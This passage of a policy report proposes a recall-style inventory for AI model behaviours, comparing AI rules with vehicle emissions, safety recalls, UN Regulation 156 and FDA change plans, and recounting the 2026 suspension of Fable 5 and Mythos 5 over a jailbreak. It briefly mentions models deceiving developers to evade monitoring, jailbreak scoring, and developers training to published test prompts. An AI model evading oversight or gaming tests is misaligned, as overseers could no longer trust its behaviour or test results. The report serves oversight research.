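The Commission can also learn about faults from other people, but the route depends on who they are. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that engineers and others with inside knowledge can report anonymously. A company that builds on someone else's model can complain if it suspects the provider has broken the rules. The general complaints tool does not cover model providers' duties, so it is the wrong place for an ordinary user to report that a model's documentation omits something.

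### State laws and the White House accord

The United States has no comparable federal law, but some states have acted. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to hire any.

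SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The law therefore requires assessments of these risks but not a search for others. Developers must report certain incidents to the state, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only after someone has noticed the behaviour.

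AB 2013, another California law, applies to a broader range of updates. It covers any update that materially changes what a generative AI system does or how well it works, including changes from finetuning. But it only requires the developer to publish information about the training data, not to test the new version.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

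On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia presented a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. They also pledged to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices.

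Monitoring whether a system follows human intentions covers more than SB 53's list of catastrophes and could include a search for unlisted behaviours. But a voluntary pledge creates no legal duty to search or to test again after an update. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about untested settings, so hiring an auditor would not by itself solve the problem.

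### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI soon made a similar commitment. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

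An embedded evaluator could solve a problem that ordinary outside audits have with undocumented functions. The evaluator could hear doubts like those some OpenAI employees had about GPT-4o's tone, and design a test before the release. They could also learn of an update in advance, while customers may not hear of it until after its release.

Independence is harder to secure. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting company Accenture, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The EU regulation requires the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with a provider over at least the previous 12 months,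 so the Commission would have to examine Accenture's contracts with Anthropic before appointing it to evaluate Claude.

Anthropic and OpenAI also disagree with evaluators about what evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing unnamed sources, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over this. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened in some of its talks. Anthropic told Reuters that it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

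Redactions could badly damage a behavioural inventory. The conditions in an entry may reveal how the company trains its models or connects its tools, but if the company removes them, other people can't check the finding or recognise the same fault in a different product. A confidential version for regulators would partly solve this, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends full reports for company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

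Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. Contracts that protect employees who answer evaluators' questions would help evaluators learn about model behaviours that staff have noticed but not written down.

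## How do recall systems in other industries handle undocumented functions?

Cars and medical devices also contain software, so they can have functions that their manufacturers never declared, and they can change after sale. Regulators address this with rules on what a manufacturer must record, what counts as a fault, which products it affects, how to fix it, and how to check the manufacturer's claims. The table compares two American systems for vehicles, a United Nations regulation on vehicle software, and the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules for planned changes to medical devices.

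| | US vehicle emissions | US vehicle safety recalls | UN Regulation 156 | FDA change plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declared list | Everything that adjusts the emission controls | None before a defect appears | Software relevant to each approval | Changes the maker intends to make |
| Affected products | Vehicles covered by a certificate | Individual vehicles, by identification number | Vehicles the update is meant for | Versions of one authorised device |
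| What counts as a fault | Weaker emission control in normal use, without an accepted reason | An unreasonable safety risk, or a breach of a safety standard | A change that breaks the terms of approval | Failing a test agreed in advance |
| Remedy | Emissions recall | Free repair, replacement or refund | New approval, or restoring the old software if installation fails | Holding back the change |
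| Check | Laboratory and road tests | Progress reports and investigations | Audits, and numbers readable from the car | Review before the change, monitoring after it |

### Declaring what alters the emission controls

An engine sometimes has to run with weaker emission controls. For example, engines recirculate exhaust gas to reduce nitrogen oxides, but an overheating engine may need to recirculate less. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Compliance Provisions for Control of Air Pollution* defines an auxiliary emission control device (AECD) as any element of design that senses temperature, speed, gear or any other parameter to activate, modulate, delay or deactivate part of the emission control system. An AECD can be software alone, because software counts as an element of design.

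Before selling a model, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its application must list every auxiliary emission control device (AECD), justify each one, and state which parameters it senses and controls. If an AECD makes the emission controls less effective, the carmaker must also explain why it isn't a banned "defeat device". An AECD is a defeat device if it weakens the controls under conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use, unless the official tests substantially include those conditions, the vehicle needs the AECD for protection from damage or accident, or the AECD does no more than starting the engine requires. There is also an exception for some emergency vehicles.

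The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for an application for certification* specifies what heavy-duty engine manufacturers must report about each auxiliary emission control device (AECD). This invented entry covers the main items.

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | Protect the engine from overheating |
| What it senses, and why | Coolant temperature, as a sign of heat in the cylinder head |
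| Threshold | Starts at 110 °C |
| What it changes | Cuts exhaust gas recirculation by up to 60% |
| Calibration | Table of the cut at each temperature |
| Precedence | Overrides the device that manages cold starts |
| Coverage by official tests | None, because the engine stays below 110 °C |
| Damage without it | Cracked cylinder head |

The last two items show a regulator where to look. If the official tests never activate a device, a good test result is no evidence of how the device affects emissions. Carmakers must also notify EPA when they change a vehicle during its production run, describing the change, the reason for it, the vehicles affected and the effect on emissions.

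### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Information requirements* (2011) shows that manufacturers had to list auxiliary emission control devices (AECDs) well before the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen's list omitted software in its diesel cars that used the steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to recognise the official laboratory test, in which a car follows a fixed sequence of speeds on rollers. The emission controls worked properly during the test, but the software weakened them on the road.

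Carmakers already had to test some customers' cars after sale, but this was unlikely to expose the software. These tests largely repeat the laboratory driving cycles, so a car whose software detects the cycle can pass at any mileage. If half of the cars tested emit at least 1.3 times the limit, the current rules generally require a second round of tests on about ten cars, but this round uses the same cycles.

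In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally met it on the road as well, so the demands of road driving were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' excess emissions.

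The researchers had found a difference between two conditions, but they didn't know its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and in December 2014 recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. When California's regulator tested updated cars, emissions had fallen only a little. Volkswagen had by then faced more than a year of questions, but it admitted to the hidden software in September 2015 only after EPA and California refused to approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results.

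Later that month, EPA told carmakers that it would add tests under other driving conditions, and it declined to describe them in advance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices* (2011) already allowed EPA to test any vehicle under conditions that drivers could expect in normal use. The European Union, which had been developing a road test before the scandal, began requiring one for new car types in September 2017. It also made carmakers declare their auxiliary emission strategies, the European equivalent of AECDs.

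EPA's new tests soon led to another case. In January 2017, the agency accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose at least eight AECDs in about 104,000 diesel vehicles. EPA had not yet decided whether any of them were defeat devices, but leaving them out of the application was itself a violation. A major advantage of a compulsory list is that a regulator can act on an omission without first proving that the function is harmful or that anyone meant to cheat.

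EPA also checks between the temperatures used in its standard tests. For carbon monoxide, the Code of Federal Regulations draws a straight line between the limit at 25 °F and the limit at 68 °F:

G(T) = L₂₅ + (L₆₈ − L₂₅) × (T − 25)/43,

where G(T) is the guideline at temperature T, and L₂₅ and L₆₈ are the two limits. With invented limits of 10 and 4 grams per mile, the guideline at 46.5 °F would be 7. EPA could investigate a car that emitted 8 at that temperature. A car that exceeded the cold-test limit would automatically count as having a defeat device. The carmaker can't pass by tuning the controls only for the test temperatures, and EPA doesn't have to find the code responsible.

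When EPA investigates a suspected defeat device, the carmaker has to show that its design doesn't weaken the emission controls unnecessarily. EPA can demand the algorithms, calibrations and design strategies for driving both inside and outside the official tests. Emissions regulators can therefore start from a discrepancy on the road and then ask for the code, whereas aviation's coverage rules rely on examining the program itself to find unrequired code.

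If vehicles fail to conform, the recall rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) provide for a notice to the manufacturer, a remedial plan, notification of owners, and records of the work. A 2016 settlement covering Volkswagen's smaller diesel engines went further, requiring the company to buy back or modify at least 85% of the affected cars or pay an additional penalty.

### What a US safety recall records

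The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a vehicle recall for a defect that nobody anticipated, even if the vehicle meets every safety standard. Recalls don't depend on a list of functions, because the law covers defects in performance, construction, components or materials that create an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that a component can be defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, including foreseeable misuse. The government didn't have to identify the engineering cause of the failures.

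Once a manufacturer or NHTSA decides that a defect affects safety, the manufacturer has five working days to report it. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), the first report must identify the manufacturer, the vehicles and the defect. Other details can follow when the manufacturer has confirmed them. The full report includes:

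- the model, model year and production dates of the affected vehicles, and how they differ from similar vehicles left out of the recall
- the number of vehicles that might have the defect, and the estimated percentage that do
- a description of the defect and the safety risk
- a chronology of the events behind the decision, including warranty claims and field reports
- the remedy, and the dates for notifying owners and dealers.

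If 100,000 cars might have a cracked bolt and the manufacturer estimates that 1% do, about 1,000 are dangerous. But nobody knows which ones, so all 100,000 owners get a notice. The manufacturer also has to justify how it decided which vehicles to recall, which gives NHTSA a way to challenge a recall that is too narrow. If the faulty part came from a supplier, the supplier must name every manufacturer that bought it for new vehicles or equipment.

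In a vehicle recall, the manufacturer lists each affected vehicle by its unique identification number, with the owner's name and address and whether the vehicle has received the remedy. It also reports its progress to NHTSA for six quarters, or until it has fixed every vehicle if that happens sooner. These reports separate repaired vehicles from those that needed no repair and those the manufacturer could not reach because of export, theft, scrapping or another reason. A single completion rate would hide these differences. In a recall of 100,000 cars, for example, the manufacturer might have repaired 70,000, found 5,000 without the defect and failed to reach 4,000, with the other 21,000 still awaiting inspection.

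When a dealer would do the repair, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required the notice to owners to describe the work and estimate how long it would take. A rule NHTSA adopted in 2013 moved manufacturers' recall reports to an online portal and made recall completion information available online, so owners don't have to wait for a letter.

### Why a software update can be a recall

A carmaker can now fix some defects by sending software to the car over a wireless connection. American law still treats this as a recall, because the duty to report depends on the defect, not on how the carmaker fixes it. This meaning of "recall" is broader than the EU AI Act's definition, which doesn't mention repairs.

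Tesla sent out an update that helped its Autopilot driver-assistance system detect emergency vehicles' lights in the dark, but did not file a recall. In October 2021, NHTSA told the company that a manufacturer must file one if an update mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. Otherwise, a company could correct a dangerous fault without leaving a public record of which cars had it, when the company learned of it, or how many remained uncorrected.

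A recall can also concern a function that works as its designers intended. In October 2020, Tesla released an update to its Full Self-Driving Beta software that let cars roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour. In early 2022, it recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the feature with another update, without taking the cars off the road.

A record that a recall update was installed doesn't show whether the update works or whether all of it is turned on. In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention. NHTSA opened an investigation into the remedy the following April, citing crashes in updated cars. It also noted that owners had to choose to turn on part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

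### Software identification under UN Regulation 156

In the United States, carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the safety standards. Many other countries use type approval, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. After a software update, a car may no longer match the approved type. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, addresses this problem, and the European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024.

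The regulation uses a software identification number called the RXSWIN, where X is the number of the regulation that the software helps the vehicle meet. Steering software, for example, falls under UN Regulation 79, so its number is R79SWIN. Anyone with a suitable reader can get the number through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions behind each number, along with checksums or similar data. If the car doesn't store the number, the manufacturer has to declare the software versions to the authority and make those readable instead.

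The number changes only when a software change requires extending the approval or getting a new one. Two cars with the same number may therefore run different software if the manufacturer judged the difference irrelevant to approval. An inspector who wants to know exactly what is installed also needs the software versions and checksums.

Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must identify which vehicles it is for and check that it is compatible with their last known configuration. The manufacturer must also assess and record whether the update affects any approved system, and whether it adds, alters or enables a function that was absent or disabled at the time of approval. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority before releasing it.

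The regulation requires the manufacturer to look for new functions, but the manufacturer can still miss them. For example, an update meant to save battery power might also delay the steering assistance after a cold start. If the manufacturer's tests reveal the delay, the assessment should stop the update from going out under the old approval. If nobody tests a cold start, the manufacturer may record in good faith that steering is unaffected, and the R79SWIN will stay the same.

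An authority or its technical service audits the manufacturer's process for managing updates and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It also checks how the process works on the vehicle type. This is practical for a company that releases many updates because the authority doesn't have to test each one, but it leaves much of the judgement to the manufacturer. If an over-the-air update fails to install, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This safeguard doesn't cover a harmful update that installs correctly, so removing one depends on the manufacturer or on other laws that let authorities order a recall.

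### Planned changes to medical devices

A company that sells an AI-enabled medical device in the United States may want to retrain it on new data several times a year. Each significant change would normally require a new submission to the FDA. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the company will test them. If the company follows the plan, it can make those changes without another submission. The FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

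According to the guidance, a plan should have three parts. The first describes each intended change. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining and evaluating the model, and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks, including how the changes might affect one another. The device must keep its intended use, so a company can't use a plan to turn a program that detects strokes into one that detects tumours.

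A hypothetical program detects strokes on scans from two makes of scanner. Its plan might allow the company to add a third make by retraining the program. The protocol could require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, the share of strokes detected, to be at least 90%. If the retrained program detects 285 of 300 strokes, its measured sensitivity is 95% and the lower end is about 92%, so it passes. If it detects 19 of 20, the measured sensitivity is the same, but the lower end is only about 76%, so it fails. The company would also have to repeat the tests on the two original makes, because retraining might have made the program worse at reading their scans.

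Agreeing on the threshold beforehand stops the company from lowering it after a disappointing result. If a change fails, the company should record the failure and not release the change. A change outside the plan may need a new submission, and departing from the plan can make the device unlawful to sell.

The weakness is that both the company and the FDA have to predict what might go wrong. In the stroke example, retraining could make the program miss strokes in children. If the plan includes no separate test on children, a few missed cases may barely affect overall sensitivity, and the update will pass. The guidance therefore recommends monitoring devices after an update and having a way to respond if performance falls.

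If a fault reaches patients, the FDA's ordinary recall rules apply. They cover corrections as well as removals, so a company can carry out a recall by repairing the software while hospitals keep the device. If the company makes a correction to reduce a risk to health, it generally has to report the correction within ten working days, even if the update that caused the fault passed every test in the plan.

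## How would a recall-style inventory work for an AI model?

No developer or regulator runs a recall system for the behaviours of AI models, but most of the parts exist, and the scheme below combines them. It takes the declared list from vehicle-emissions rules, the record of affected products from vehicle recalls, the version numbers from UN Regulation 156, and the pass mark agreed before a test from the FDA's change plans. The parts specific to AI are less settled. Rao and colleagues found that methods and even common terms for monitoring deployed systems are at an early stage.

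### What an entry contains

An entry describes the behaviour precisely enough for a stranger to decide whether an answer shows it. "Switches language" is too vague, because it also describes a model that translates on request. The entry also lists the input, number of turns, tools, system prompt and sampling settings under which the behaviour appears.

The rate needs an interval because most estimates come from a few hundred answers. If a behaviour appears in k of n answers, and p̂ = k/n, the 95% Wilson interval is

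(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

This interval still works when k is small or zero. The rate applies only under the stated conditions, so a developer also needs to know how often users create those conditions. Public chat logs such as WildChat can give a rough estimate.

The entry lists every version of the model as "found", "not found" or "not tested", because a reader might mistake a blank for "not found". It can also include conflicting claims about which versions are affected. OpenAI dates its models' habit of mentioning goblins from GPT-5.1 but says it may have started earlier, while the community wiki *Rare LLM behaviours* lists GPT-5 Thinking among the affected models. An inventory could record both claims until someone measures how often GPT-5's answers mention goblins.

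Severity is the worst harm that one occurrence could plausibly cause, and it stays separate from the rate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes four criteria for scoring jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards:

- how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
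- how easily someone could obtain it.

These criteria suit faults that people exploit. When a fault harms someone without being exploited, whether they would notice and whether they could undo the damage matter more. Anyone would notice DeepSeek-R1 refusing to write code for a project related to Falun Gong, but few would spot the extra security flaws in its code for a customer in Tibet.

The remaining fields are evidence, status, remedy and retest. The entry below covers one of the odder behaviours in WeirdChat, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question in Russian.

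| Field | Entry | Real or invented |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | Answers an English question in Russian without a request to do so | Real |
| Conditions | One prompt about an overcrowded lifeboat, with tags marking off the scenario and the task | Real |
| Rewordings | 6 of 20 produced Russian at least once in 100 answers | Invented |
| Rate | 12 of 400 answers to the original prompt, or 3% (95% interval 1.7% to 5.2%) | Invented |
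| Affected version | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, identified by the hash of its weights | Model real, hash not given |
| Later version | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, not tested | Version real, status invented |
| Settings | Downloaded weights, no system prompt, no top-k or top-p limit | Invented |
| Severity | Low in a general chatbot, moderate in an emergency helpline | Invented |
| Evidence | Published transcript | Real |
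| Further evidence | 400 saved answers, with the 12 in Russian checked by a person | Invented |
| Cause | Unknown | Real |
| Status | Confirmed, with a temporary remedy | Invented |
| Remedy | Software that checks the language and asks the model again | Invented |
| Retest | No Russian in 175 answers to the original prompt with the remedy on | Invented |

### From discovery to retest

Anyone could open an entry by sending in the input, the answer, the name of the model and where they used it, and the entry's status would then be "reported". US vehicle recalls also begin with a short report, and the manufacturer adds details later. In a wiki entry that fits this description, the contributor mentions that Claude Opus 4.8 seems to slip words from other languages into its answers, but had seen little evidence beyond tweets.

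In triage, a tester tries to reproduce the behaviour, estimates how often it occurs, and changes one condition at a time to see which ones matter. The tester also has to find which part of the deployed system causes it. A server error could explain the Russian answer, since one at Anthropic once put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers without any change to the model's weights. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has open weights, so a tester can run the downloaded weights and then send the same prompt to several hosts. If only one host returns Russian, its software is the likely cause.

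Triage also sets the reporting deadline. US carmakers have five working days to report a safety defect. Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages* describes a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. A minor fault, such as a stray answer in Russian, could wait for a monthly list.

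The notice should go to everyone who can act on it, and should describe the symptom, the conditions in which it appears and what to do in the meantime. Companies that host models can already reach their customers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI announces model retirements by email and on a web page, and it could announce faults the same way. Unlike a carmaker, the developer of an open-weight model has no list of owners. It can put a warning on the download page and write to the hosts it knows, and companies that keep a bill of materials can check whether they use the model.

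To catch the unwanted Russian answers, a host could add a program that checks the language of each answer and asks the model again if it is wrong. If the model wrongly answers in Russian 3% of the time, both attempts would be in Russian only 0.09% of the time. The program would have to recognise when a user wants Russian, such as for a translation, so testers should also count how often it rejects a correct answer.

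To verify the remedy, a tester repeats the original prompt. The chance that an unchanged fault with rate p stays hidden through n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 3%, an unchanged fault would stay hidden through 100 answers only about 5% of the time. But the true rate could be as low as 1.7%, which raises that chance to 18%. The tester should therefore plan for the lower end of the interval, where it takes about 175 answers to bring the chance back down to about 5%, and should also try new rewordings, because a remedy may work only on the published prompt.

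### What an update does to old entries

Ten days after Transluce published WeirdChat, DeepSeek released new weights. Willison's (2026) blog post *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* quotes the company's claim that they have "substantially enhanced agentic capabilities". That claim does not show whether the model still answers the lifeboat question in Russian. The old inventory entry still applies to the old weights, which people can still run, and the new version starts as "not tested".

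A new version with adjustable settings needs more than one retest. When Willison asked the new DeepSeek model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, it produced a mangled bicycle at the default level of reasoning and a much better one at the high level. That difference is reason enough to record the reasoning level in every entry, though two drawings are too few to show how often each level succeeds.

The goblins returned in GPT-5.5 after OpenAI had withdrawn the Nerdy personality, so a remedy shouldn't close an entry for good. An inventory would have reopened the entry automatically when GPT-5.5 was released. The later instruction in the Codex prompt would then need its own line, because it changed one deployed system but not the model's weights.

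### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government caused something very close to a recall of two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, especially against cyberattacks, and released Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

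The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

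If someone had opened an inventory entry for this episode, they could have filled it in only partly from the public accounts.

| Field | What became public |
| --- | --- |
| Behaviour | Amazon researchers had reported a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards |
| Rate | Anthropic gave no success rate for the technique |
| Affected versions | The directive covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Severity | Anthropic and the government disagreed |
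| Evidence | Anthropic summarised its own tests, but the government did not publish the directive |
| Remedy | A new filter, and promises to the government |
| Retest | Anthropic reported that the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases |
| Status | Both models restored, though the government can restrict them again |

The main dispute was over how severe the jailbreak was. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, but that it understood the concern to be the reported jailbreak. It tested less capable models, including some from other companies, and found that they could produce the same results. The jailbreak would therefore score low on the first of Anthropic's own criteria, which is how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and it developed the criteria after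 the suspension.

The government gave a different reason. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told a congressional committee the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. A Wall Street Journal report had linked the directive to concerns that Amazon's chief executive raised with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

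Anthropic's argument that one failure of its safeguards had given attackers nothing new doesn't address Kessler's point about who might get hold of the model at all. The scope of the directive fits Kessler's account better, because a way past Fable 5's safeguards isn't an obvious reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the directive or the evaluation behind it.

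The legal basis also differs from that of a vehicle recall. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the government most likely used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The Act controls who may receive a product, so the department could act without establishing a defect. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* nevertheless calls the episode a recall. The effect fits that term under the EU AI Act, which counts disabling the use of an AI system as a recall, but nobody applied a recall procedure.

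Anthropic's technical remedy was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable 5. When it blocks a request, the user is notified and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reports that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, but doesn't say how many. "Over 99%" is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. For example, it could mean one failure in 150 attempts, which would give a Wilson interval of about 0.1% to 3.7% for the failure rate. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, tried both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

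On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions set out in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can restore the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

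AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* criticises Anthropic for making only vague statements about what changed technically. This is a little harsh, since the company did describe the classifier. But the public still can't tell how much the decision to lift the controls depended on the classifier and how much on the promises, so another developer couldn't work out what it must do to get a suspended model back.

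An inventory could have required both sides to state which behaviour and versions they meant and what result would end the suspension, though it wouldn't have resolved their disagreement over severity. Some of those details can reasonably come later, because a government that believes an attack is imminent can't wait for 400 sampled answers. It could suspend a model on a short first report and then have a fixed number of days to supply the evidence, with a confidential version for anything that would help an attacker. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law.

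### Remedies for hosted models

Three years earlier, *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) had described less drastic options. Its procedure draws on how cybersecurity teams handle incidents and has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. The paper groups possible corrections into restrictions on users, on frequency of access, on capabilities or features, and on types of use, with shutdown as the last resort.

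The right correction depends on the conditions in the entry. If a fault appears only in long conversations, as Gemma 3's breakdowns did, a host could reset the session after a few turns, though that would irritate users. If an agent deletes files, the host can remove its access to the file system. A limit on requests per hour reduces the scale of an attack but doesn't help someone who gets dangerous medical advice from a single question.

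Rollback replaces a faulty version with an earlier one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It is quick if the old version is still available, but it brings back any fault that the update had fixed. If each version had an inventory, the developer could compare the two before rolling back. O'Brien and colleagues also allow for withdrawing several versions at once when nobody knows whether the previous one is safe.

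Preparation might have made the June suspension less severe. *Deployment Corrections* recommends keeping a list of approved users who can retain access when everyone else loses it, and arranging fallback systems for customers who depend on the model. A list of organisations whose users had proved their nationality could have met the directive's terms from the first day, though it would not have helped foreign customers, who needed a substitute. Restoring Mythos 5 to selected US organisations two weeks later was a similar measure.

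Suspension becomes harder as more people rely on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days, too soon for many businesses to depend on either. By contrast, Anthropic described its suspended models as a commercial product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Hendrix reports in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* that a group of cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order. Losing a model is also a safety problem for a company that uses it to find weaknesses in its own systems.

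*Beyond Training* reports that four vendors already have partial versions of a documented off-switch, which covers slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a model and closing the whole service. Contracts need to allow these measures in advance, or a developer may hesitate to use them.

### Remedies for open weights

*Deployment Corrections* expressly leaves out models with public weights, because its restrictions are largely unenforceable on them. The table compares the main options.

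| Remedy | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return to an earlier version | The host switches its users over | Each user has to replace their own copy |
| Add a filter | The host applies it to every request | People running their own copy can remove it |
| Limit users or requests | The host can do this by account | Only companies that host the model can do it |
| Retrain the model | Users get the new weights automatically | Users have to download the new weights |
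| Suspend the model | The host turns it off | Websites can stop offering it, but existing copies still work |

If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, Anthropic could have published a new classifier on 30 June, but anyone who wanted to misuse the model would have run it without the classifier.

A recall of open weights would therefore consist mainly of warnings and replacements. The developer could publish the hash of the faulty file, and programs that load models could check for it and alert the user. This would reach people who want a working model and missed the announcement. It wouldn't stop anyone who deliberately keeps the faulty version, and it would miss compressed or finetuned copies, which have different hashes. Companies that host the model could act faster, since a handful of them may serve many of its users. Because these remedies are weak, there is more reason to search for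 severe faults before release.

### Would the list ever end?

A model can behave in endless ways, and an automated search can produce inventory entries faster than people can read them, but retesting those entries is cheap. Some of WeirdChat's about 1,300 patterns appear in only 1% of answers, so a clean retest needs about 300 answers per pattern. Even if all the patterns belonged to one model, retesting them would take 390,000 answers. At the prices Willison gives for the new DeepSeek model, with 200 tokens per question and 1,000 per answer, this would cost about $120.

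Checking the answers takes the most work. A judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag up to 3,900 of them, which would take someone 130 hours to read at two minutes each. Some faults would also look fixed by chance. An unchanged fault that appears in 1% of answers has about a 5% chance of producing 300 clean ones, so if all 1,300 faults had that rate and none had gone away, about 65 would look fixed. A severe entry should therefore need a larger retest before anyone closes it.

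An inventory can stay manageable if the work on each entry depends on its severity. Harmless quirks could get one line and an automatic retest, while severe faults go through the full procedure. Similar prompts should share an entry, as they do in WeirdChat. The inventory would still be incomplete, but it could still be useful, just as an incomplete list of car defects helps owners.

### Would it help people misuse models?

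A precise entry gives the conditions that produce a behaviour, so an entry for a dangerous behaviour would tell readers how to produce it. The public entry could instead name the type of fault, the affected versions and the remedy, while the prompts go only to the developer, regulators and companies that need to test their products. Anthropic's new reporting programme similarly lets security researchers submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 to the company for review.

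Keeping a fault's trigger secret stops customers from reproducing and checking the fault, and a company could use that secrecy to hide embarrassing behaviour. One useful criterion for withholding a technique is how easily someone could obtain it. If it is already widely available online, withholding it mainly keeps defenders from learning about it. Publishing a trigger is riskier for open-weight models, because it exposes every copy that nobody has replaced. The conditions that trigger the most dangerous faults in those models may have to stay confidential indefinitely.

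### Would developers train to the list, or stop looking?

A developer could train a model on the exact prompts in its inventory entries and declare the faults fixed. The inventory's operator can make this harder by keeping some rewordings of each prompt hidden. If the Russian answers stop for the published lifeboat question but continue for the hidden rewordings, the developer has fixed only the response to the published prompt. The developer could see the hidden prompts once testers send them to its servers, so the operator would need to keep writing new ones.

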